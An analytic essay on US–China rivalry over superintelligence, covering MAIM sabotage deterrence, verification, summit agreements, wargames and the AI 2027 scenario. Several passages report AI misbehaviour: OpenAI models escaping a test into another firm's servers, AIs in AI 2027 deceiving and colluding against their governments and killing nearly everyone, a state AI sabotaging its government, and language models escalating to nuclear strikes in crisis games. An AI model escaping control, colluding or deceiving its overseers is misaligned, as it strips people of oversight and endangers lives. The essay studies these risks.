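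Chinese officials mostly describe AI as a way to strengthen the economy and the state, although in 2017 their government also set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials concentrate on spreading AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Bequelin (2026) traces this approach in *Shooting the Suns* to the 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping made science and technology central to the country's development. He argues that talk of a "race" hides how differently China and the United States think about AI.

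In June 2026, for example, a Communist Party journal published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"). In it, Yang (2026) calls AI a new tool of production and warns that treating it as a mysterious digital life form could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang thinks China's strengths are its electricity supply, its factories, its data and a government that can concentrate resources. He admits that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the best training chips and has been better at following than at inventing. He wants it to take the lead by putting AI to work in industry instead of copying what he sees as the West's habit of piling up chips and power.

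Leaders who think this way have little reason to start a preventive war over AI. They expect a long competition in which China's factories matter a lot. At worst, this resembles the slow decline in the model. Even without believing in an intelligence explosion, they might feel threatened by export controls and see American policy as an attempt to hold China back. Bequelin writes that science has a special place in China partly because it helped rescue the country from foreign aggression, and that American pressure now shapes how the Chinese state approaches AI.

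Chinese discussion of AI's dangers has changed during 2026. In July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into another company's servers, Zhong (2026) took the risk of losing control seriously in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Zhong criticised the United States for paying too little attention to safety and objected to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. But in September, China dismissed the latest American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times that describes social disruption as Beijing's more immediate fear.

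Then, on 16 November, *Qiushi* itself warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took the article as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down. It warned that AI could turn on everyone, not that the United States would use AI to dominate China.

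Chinese companies may take self-improving AI more seriously than their government does. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and adds that such views can change quickly.

Party journals publish what the Party wants people to read, so China's leaders may be more worried in private than the journals suggest. If they aren't, a preventive attack over AI is unlikely for now. They would also be hard to frighten into surrendering, because leaders who doubt that superintelligence can disarm them will doubt an ultimatum that depends on it. Anything that convinced them it could would make both an attack and a surrender more likely, and the attack could come first because they wouldn't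 have to wait for an ultimatum.

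## Could threats of sabotage or agreed restraint head off a monopoly?

Short of full-scale war, a state that is falling behind can sabotage its rival's AI or threaten to. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on that threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state trying to dominate the others through AI must expect one of them to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that this expectation will deter it from trying. Some critics would prefer that the great powers promise not to interfere with each other's AI.

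### How MAIM is meant to work

The trigger for sabotage is an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which a rival would have two reasons to stop. A state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a state that lost control of one could endanger its rivals' survival as well as its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are particularly worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI, each working 100 times faster than a human researcher.

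The rival's response could go up a ladder, from spying to war.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's workplace messages or hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or the power plant that supplies it |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
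| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a hacker might spoil one without the developer realising. But the same unpredictability could lead a company to blame China for a training run that failed because of an ordinary bug.

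*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as "the default", meaning that it already exists without a treaty, because AI projects are much easier to attack than to protect. Data centres sit above ground, where nothing can currently defend them against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A buried site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

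For the same reason, they oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot the site, and many of the scientists would have to be Chinese citizens. They think Beijing might treat the attempt as a severe escalation even if the project never produced a superintelligence.

If MAIM already exists, it has had little visible effect. OpenAI and Anthropic are openly automating their AI research, which is close to what MAIM is supposed to deter. There is no public sign that a foreign government has slowed either company, or that either company expects one to. China may have sabotaged something in secret, or its leaders may not think the danger is close, but either way the threat doesn't appear to be deterring the companies.

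Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that the arrangement would need maintenance. They want governments to explain the ladder to each other in advance and put large data centres far from cities. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They hope states will use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would let them leave harmless data centres alone.

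### A line that both sides can see

AI research has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS raised this problem in 2025, and also doubted that sabotage would work reliably. In a later article for IAPS, Delaney explains that a leading state could add computing power and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that its rival never saw a sudden change that justified an attack.

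Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics later in 2025. They proposed the start of an intelligence recursion as the red line, and argued that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that no NATO country ever would. He adds that a rival could start with a small cyberattack to show where its line was.

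The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing, because NATO can track a Russian jet on radar. A rival could decide that AI must not lead more than half of Anthropic's research, but it would have trouble finding out when the company had passed that limit.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the line should not be drawn at a recursion because a rival that waited for one might be too late to stop it. He wants states to act on earlier signs that outsiders can see, such as the amount of computing power. This would give them more time but also put ordinary businesses at risk, since a data centre used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

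### Detecting a breach in time

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr repeats an objection he first made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They doubt that any government's intelligence about a rival's AI would be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they fear the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

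Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that an American laboratory has begun a recursion. A spy then reports that it has. If the spy would detect a real recursion nine times out of ten, but would also report one a tenth of the time when none had begun, the chance that the report is true is only 32 per cent (0.045 / [0.045 + 0.095]).

In the previous section's example, a state attacked only if its rival was more than 50 per cent likely to be guilty, but a cheaper way to attack lowered that threshold to 25 per cent. By that reasoning, the spy's report would not justify a missile strike but would justify a cyberattack, even though the target was probably innocent. Cheap, deniable sabotage therefore makes the threat more believable but also makes states more likely to attack by mistake.

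Delaney is more hopeful about detection. He expects an intelligence explosion to last months or years, long enough for China to notice, and thinks American companies probably won't be secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. He thinks China could still miss it if a breakthrough came suddenly, or if Chinese experts doubted until too late that today's methods could lead to superintelligence.

### Carrying out the threat

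According to Mazarr and his colleagues, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. China would find it harder, because the United States has bombers and bases in Asia, while the Chinese missiles that can reach American data centres are designed to carry nuclear warheads. If China put conventional explosives on one, the officers watching it approach could not tell that it wasn't nuclear. China would therefore probably have to rely on hackers and on agents inside the United States.

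Delaney also thinks missile strikes on civilian AI projects are so far outside international norms that leaders might not seriously consider them in time. Those norms may be changing. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that, according to analysts, both the United States and Iran had attacked data centres around the Persian Gulf. Iran also reportedly threatened to attack the Stargate AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid. But those countries were already at war, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a government would start a war over AI.

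The lagging state also has a timing problem. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably prevent an attack. The threat of sabotage would therefore be weakest when the lagging state most needed it.

### Damage that lasts

Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so one six-month delay would almost close the gap, as long as the United States didn't also delay Chinese AI. But holding the United States back for five years would take ten such delays, and American companies would learn from each attack. Destroying a data centre also leaves the researchers' knowledge intact.

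China could cause longer delays in other ways. Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, and they would take a long time to replace if China destroyed them. Delaney suggests that China could also plant hidden malicious code in American models, or claim that it had. The US military would hesitate to trust those models with anything important. Such a claim would be so easy to make that the US government might not believe it, but its engineers would still have to check the models.

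The surest method on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse could damage the grid and electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. But it would be a nuclear attack, and the United States would probably respond to it as one. The actions a lagging state might believably take tend to cause short delays, while those that would stop a project for years could start a nuclear war.

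### One critic's odds

Delaney estimates the chance of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out effective sabotage, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

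His figures also imply about a 17 per cent chance of a confrontation in which China has attacked and neither side has given way. The chance that China carries out effective sabotage is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), and the United States refuses to back down in 40 per cent of those cases. Such a confrontation wouldn't necessarily lead to war, since the United States might move its AI into hardened sites and carry on. Delaney also warns that the estimates affect one another, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected a fierce response.

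Mazarr mainly objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that the Cold War powers avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, since the other could always retaliate. Under MAIM, states keep the peace by being ready to strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reply that MAIM doesn't replace nuclear deterrence, which would still limit how far a dispute over sabotage could escalate. That answer is reasonable for now, but it becomes weaker if the disputed AI project might disable the nuclear weapons.

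Their plan also has conflicting aims. They want governments to be able to spy on and sabotage each other's AI, but they also want to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing. But criminals might find the gaps left open for Chinese intelligence.

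### American plans to stop China

In a CNAS paper from August 2026, Jacob Stokes considered the opposite case, in which China gets to AGI first. He recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. At an online event in early September, Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. The options he discussed range from diplomacy and espionage to bombing Chinese data centres.

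Stokes was asking officials only to plan for strikes, and he acknowledged that strikes could lead to a full-scale war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres over what they might do in future.

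The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin responded within days. He used to edit the Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, but doesn't speak for the government. The Taiwanese news outlet 愛傳媒 reported his response in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告* (2026) ("US think tank lists bombing China's AI data centres as an option, Hu Xijin warns"). Hu wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and hit back at American bases and data centres in Asia and at targets in the United States. He also called for more nuclear weapons. He said he didn't want a war and hoped the threat would prevent one.

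China has more reason than the United States to make such plans, because it is behind. A planner in Beijing who followed Stokes's advice today would list data centres in Virginia and Texas, and work out how close to superintelligence OpenAI or Anthropic would have to get before China acted. American officials would probably regard that list as preparation for an attack. They might respond by dispersing the data centres or hurrying to finish the work inside them. China could react to American plans in the same way.

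Some of this is compatible with MAIM, since deterrence works only if each side knows what the other might do. But the CNAS advice differs importantly from MAIM, which is supposed to stop every state from seeking a monopoly. If the United States threatened to bomb China's AI while continuing to build its own, it would be using the threat to protect its lead, and China would have no reason to accept that. Officials who expect the first mover to win everything may want to make the threat anyway. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND exercises who saw AGI that way favoured more aggressive responses.

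CNAS also recommends discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels. The two recommendations don't have to conflict, because governments often negotiate with countries they have plans to attack. But leaks about one could easily spoil the other.

### Promising not to attack

The leading state can make a preventive attack less tempting by protecting its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or giving states that fall behind less to fear. Mazarr's plan, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", uses all three. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also be open about its policy and show restraint when it gained new capabilities, so that others didn't expect it to use them to subjugate anyone. It would also watch AI progress abroad, keep up its own research and prepare society for AI-related disasters.

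The plan relies on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps over a fairly long period, with progress much faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. If so, a state that is behind can safely wait. The evidence from late 2026 fits this view less well, since AI research has sped up and some forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers next year. But Mazarr also argues that discoveries take years to become products and weapons, and faster AI research has weakened that point much less.

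An American promise not to bomb China's data centres would protect China's AI projects, but it would not stop the United States from pulling ahead and making demands later. Mazarr admits that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. He also suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI industry, which would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed. But Beijing could see this as preparation for a secret race to superintelligence, and hidden data centres would be harder to inspect.

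Delaney suggests a promise that might be harder to break. The United States could build its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create an AI without that rule. China would have to be confident that the rule worked and that no secret model lacked it. Delaney doubts that Washington would want to restrict itself that much. He also points out that a state with a decisive advantage might decide not to disempower China, because doing so could reduce trade and divert resources from its own rapid growth. That is plausible, but few governments would rely on it for their survival.

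### Surviving a rival's lead

The lagging state could also protect itself without relying on promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes its term from nuclear planning, where commanders whose forces can "ride out" an attack don't have to fire at the first warning. A state that expected to ride out its rival's lead in AGI would have less need to attack early. It could, for example, make sure its power grids and military networks can work without the internet, stockpile essential goods and prepare to copy its rival's advances.

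Stronger nuclear forces are the most familiar form of this protection. In the earlier example of 300 targets, doubling the targets to 600 would cut the attacker's chance of destroying them all from about 5 per cent to about 0.24 per cent. China could build these forces without American permission and without trusting anyone. If the leading state wanted its rival to feel safe, it could help by limiting its missile defences.

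A larger arsenal also makes an accident more likely, and rivals may respond by building more weapons of their own. It would do little against economic pressure, propaganda, or an AI that nobody controlled. But if the main fear is an ultimatum demanding surrender, secure nuclear weapons address it more directly than anything else discussed here.

### A cartel, or a share of the benefits

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of states and firms in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, whose contributors generally think traditional arms control is badly suited to AGI. One of the cartel's purposes would be to separate military from civilian uses. That separation matters because arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy, as Vaynman and Volpe explained in a 2023 article. Both conditions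 apply to AI, so inspectors would have to look so closely to catch cheating that they would also learn secrets.

Including firms makes sense because they own most of the chips and employ most of the experts. The closest precedent is probably the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on rules for selling nuclear technology. China joined it in 2004. As a founding member of an AI cartel, China might get access to technology and a say in the rules, but a cartel set up by the United States and its allies without China would look like another round of export controls.

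Cartels also tempt their members to cheat. An oil producer that exceeds its quota earns some extra money, and the others eventually notice. If a member of an AI cartel secretly reached superintelligence, it might become permanently more powerful than the others.

Sharing the benefits of AI would reduce the lagging state's motive for war. In the model of preventive war in the previous section, that state kept the peace if it could count on a quarter of the stakes in the future. The leading state could offer money, medicines, electricity technology or computing power, but it could stop providing them at any time. Gifts it couldn't take back, such as chips installed in Chinese data centres, would reassure China more, but the leading state would be less willing to share them because they would also help China catch up.

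| Proposal | What the lagging state gets | Main weakness for that state |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A way to stop its rival's project | It may act too late or start a war |
| Promises not to attack | Safety for its own AI projects | The leader can keep pulling ahead |
| Riding out the transition | A better chance of coping with its rival's lead | It has to prepare without knowing what is coming |
| Stronger nuclear forces | Protection that doesn't require trust | Little help against economic pressure or uncontrolled AI |
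| Cartel of states and firms | A say in the rules and perhaps access to technology | Other members can cheat |
| Shared benefits | Wealth without winning the race | The leader can stop sharing |

A government could combine several of these options. For example, secure nuclear weapons would make broken promises less dangerous, and a state that felt safe might accept a smaller share of the benefits.

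### Checking that nobody is cheating

Any limit on AI needs verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other is complying. MAIM needs it too, because a threat of sabotage works only if a state that holds back can expect not to be sabotaged. Delaney thinks that without good verification, each side would feel pressure to break an agreement first.

Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose treating AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them away from smugglers and terrorists, but states could use the same methods to enforce an agreement. Officials would record every sale and transfer, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still where they should be. A chip could work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points. It could also stop working unless it regularly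 received a coded permission, or block connections to chips that weren't on an approved list.

China would be foolish to depend on chips that an American company could turn off, so the two governments would have to share control of the permissions or design the system together. The comparison with uranium is also imperfect, because the amount needed for a bomb changes slowly, while researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. A limit that was safe this year might be too generous next year. Counting chips also doesn't show whether they are being used to serve customers or design a new AI.

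To find that out, inspectors would have to examine the software, which companies and armed forces want to keep secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest having an AI examine the code inside the data centre and report only whether the site was complying, so no human inspector could carry secrets home. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". However, both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, and the state with the better AI could deceive it more easily.

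Faster AI research would also give inspectors less time to find a secret project. Suppose each monthly inspection has a 20 per cent chance of discovering one. If the project takes a year, inspectors have a 93 per cent chance of finding it before it finishes (1 minus 0.8 to the power of 12). If AI cuts the work to three months, the chance falls to 49 per cent. To keep the chance from falling, inspectors would have to improve as quickly as the research.

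Large undeclared data centres would be hard to hide from satellites, so an early agreement could concentrate on those. Compliance would be harder to check once companies learned to spread training over many smaller sites, which favours making an agreement soon, before either side has a decisive lead. Delaney recommends verification research to both supporters and critics of MAIM, because it would make an agreement possible if governments later wanted one.

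### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. When Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two governments had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

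An incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never limit AI. If a training run failed or an AI escaped from a company's computers, officials could ask the other country about it before deciding that they had been attacked, though this would help only if they believed the answers.

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could make a red line harder to describe, because a treaty banning superintelligence would need another word for it if officials already used that one for chatbots.

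Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent added that the agreement was unrelated to the two countries' competition in AI.

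The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article reports that they will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but it doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. China may have left the agreement out, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a commitment. Until both governments publish the same text, neither could easily accuse the other of violating it.

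The meeting didn't bring limits on AI development much closer. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). None of the agreements announced at these three meetings restricts the models either country can build or lets either inspect the other's data centres.

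## What have wargames and written scenarios shown?

No government has faced a superintelligent rival. To study how one might respond, researchers have asked officials to act out the situation, had language models play the leaders, and written detailed scenarios. None of the accounts below describes a human player who had to answer a demand for surrender, so they offer more evidence about the race and the danger of war than about surrender.

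### Advising the president

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They hear about a new development in AI, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do. Girven, a member of the RAND team, wrote that the team ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, using nine scenarios. Players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, an average of about 13 players per session. RAND has now run hundreds of sessions, according to its page on the games.

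Predd and colleagues ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to try to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The players often wanted more investment and looser energy regulations, and they considered giving AI companies access to classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about safety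 were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

This is roughly what the theory of preventive war predicts, since a government has more reason to take risks if it thinks second place will be permanent. But RAND let the players form their own views about the first-mover advantage, so some may have been readier to believe in it because they already favoured a hard line.

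The players also had trouble judging whether the technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. In the game, the claims came from an American company that wanted their help and could have shown them its system. A Chinese leader who received the same claims in an American ultimatum would have much less evidence for judging them.

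All the players in these exercises are on the American side, and China's decisions come from the briefing, so the players never learn how Beijing would respond to their advice. The closest they came to submission was the offer to trade part of a lead for an understanding, which would count on the scale of concessions as accepting limits on AI.

### A game in Paris

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams play both sides of the AI race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris played by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The teams decided how to spend limited resources on making AI more capable or safer, and what to do about their rivals.

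An hour into the game, in a fictional 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' research had already put human-level AI within reach by 2027, but nobody had spent anything on safety that turn. The moderator warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time and encouraged them to cooperate. They kept racing because each team doubted the others' intentions. Eventually one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and it escaped human control and killed everyone.

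Neither government in the game submitted to the other, and both lost. The game's designers think very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous, and they wrote the rules to reflect that, so the ending isn't evidence that a real race would finish this way. The game's moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told TIME he wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how fast things could go wrong.

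The players' choices are more informative, since the rules allowed them to invest in safety or make a deal. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests are hard to reconcile with their countries'. If players in Paris who can talk face to face don't trust each other enough to slow down, a leading state would probably find it hard to persuade its rival that it would make no further demands after AI limits.

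The US government has also simulated the race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials met in the White House Situation Room to anticipate American and Chinese moves and play them against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan wouldn't say how the exercises ended, so there are no public results from the players closest to the people who would make these decisions.

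### Language models as national leaders

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play both sides of a nuclear crisis. He ran 21 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

The models led two fictional countries that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads but a much bigger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Of the 30 available actions, eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to "Complete Surrender", one returned all forces to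 their pre-crisis positions, and the other 21 ranged from diplomatic protests to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one aimed at a military target. In the one exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use in 40 turns. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level at which a country targets the enemy's major cities and demands surrender.

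No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting positions. The models chose this 45 times, about 7 per cent of all choices. After a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines made a large difference, especially to GPT-5.2. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

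| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to exploit this, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

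These games suggest that if a leading state set a short deadline to deny its rival time to find countermeasures, it could push the rival into a desperate gamble. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about an imminent nuclear attack and one about a foreign plot to overthrow the government.

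The models launched full-scale nuclear attacks three times, but only Gemini did so deliberately. The game gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the model intended, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice chose a slightly less extreme action, which this rule turned into an attack on cities. In one case, it had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

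### What the models' refusal says about people

The rules probably explain much of why the models refused to concede. Whichever side chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that conceded would therefore usually lose more territory. The score also did not count dead civilians or ruined cities, so every game had a winner, including those with full-scale nuclear attacks.

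The instructions also discouraged surrender. In one story, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders and the end of the country's independence, and the models were told to consider all options. In another, whichever side hesitated faced total annihilation. In the formula for surrender, these prompts set the value of submitting close to zero, so even a simple calculation would usually come out against it.

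Payne replies to this kind of criticism that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the instructions can't have determined everything. That is a good answer about how far the models escalated, but a weaker one about concessions, where all three behaved the same way, as one would expect if the rules were responsible.

The games also tested something milder than unconditional surrender. "Complete Surrender" meant withdrawing unconditionally and paying reparations, so the losing country would have kept its own government. Neither side had any prospect of disarming the other, so the games tested whether a nuclear-armed state gives in to threats while it can still retaliate. They did not cover the case in which its deterrent has failed.

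Human leaders have behaved differently. Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba, Hácha signed away his country in a single night, and no leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between nuclear powers. Payne also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a simulated US–China crisis to language models and national security experts and found that the models were significantly more aggressive. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He adds that the human record may be misleading, because eighty years is a short time and leaders may not have faced enough pressure yet.

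The results therefore can't show how likely a president is to surrender. They are more relevant to a president who asks an AI for advice. A model that never recommends a concession could make a leader more stubborn, and one that seems cautious in ordinary tests may recommend nuclear strikes under a deadline. Newer models might behave differently from the three Payne tested, so a government would have to test its own.

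One of Payne's findings does agree with evidence about people. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear strength than its opponents but lost every time because they didn't expect it to use its weapons. This result fits the earlier comparison of a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the more determined side can beat the stronger one.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

A written scenario has no players to surprise its author, so it is best read as an argument in the form of a story. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then wrote a more hopeful one from almost the same starting point.

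The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI is working against it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In both endings, the United States is ahead and China is close enough behind to be a threat, partly because it has stolen one of OpenBrain's models.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Both countries build huge numbers of new weapons with the help of their AIs, which also help to negotiate a peace in 2029. The agreement is really a compromise between the two AIs, neither of which serves its own country, although it looks like one between the two governments. The AIs create a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030. Neither government ever surrenders to the other, but each hands its decisions to an AI that it wrongly trusts.

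In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and builds safer ones, and the US government gives the company computing power from its rivals. The United States and China sign a treaty here too, but China's AI secretly sides with the Americans. Around 2030, protests break out in China, the government's AI sabotages efforts to suppress them, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. China then joins a world government that the United States effectively controls.

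The Chinese government's fall is the closest any of these scenarios comes to a forced unconditional surrender, but it happens without most of the steps that were supposed to lead there. The United States never destroys China's missiles or sends Beijing an ultimatum. China's regime changes, which is the step just below unconditional surrender, but its leaders never agree to it. Their nuclear weapons don't protect them because the threat comes from Chinese citizens and Chinese machines.

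This result depends mainly on the assumption that China's leaders rely on an AI whose loyalty they can't check. If they kept it away from the security services, or had a second AI that they trusted to watch it, the coup might fail. The story also requires an AI that can plan a revolution years ahead and succeed on the first try. Both are possible if one side has superintelligence and the other is too rushed to make its own systems safe. But a government as concerned with political control as China's would have strong reasons to be careful.

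### What the authors have changed

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's timelines got slightly shorter again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and much shorter in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026.

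Closer competition might change how the endings of *AI 2027* work, although new dates don't. In that scenario, OpenBrain is the dominant American company and the others are 3 to 9 months behind. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant the group published early that year, puts two rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. If research runs at 10 times the ordinary pace, a one-month lead equals 10 months of ordinary progress, while a lead of 3 to 9 months equals 2.5 to 7.5 years. All three companies are American, so the shorter lead doesn't necessarily help China, but it makes it harder to assume that one organisation would decide how the United States used its advantage.

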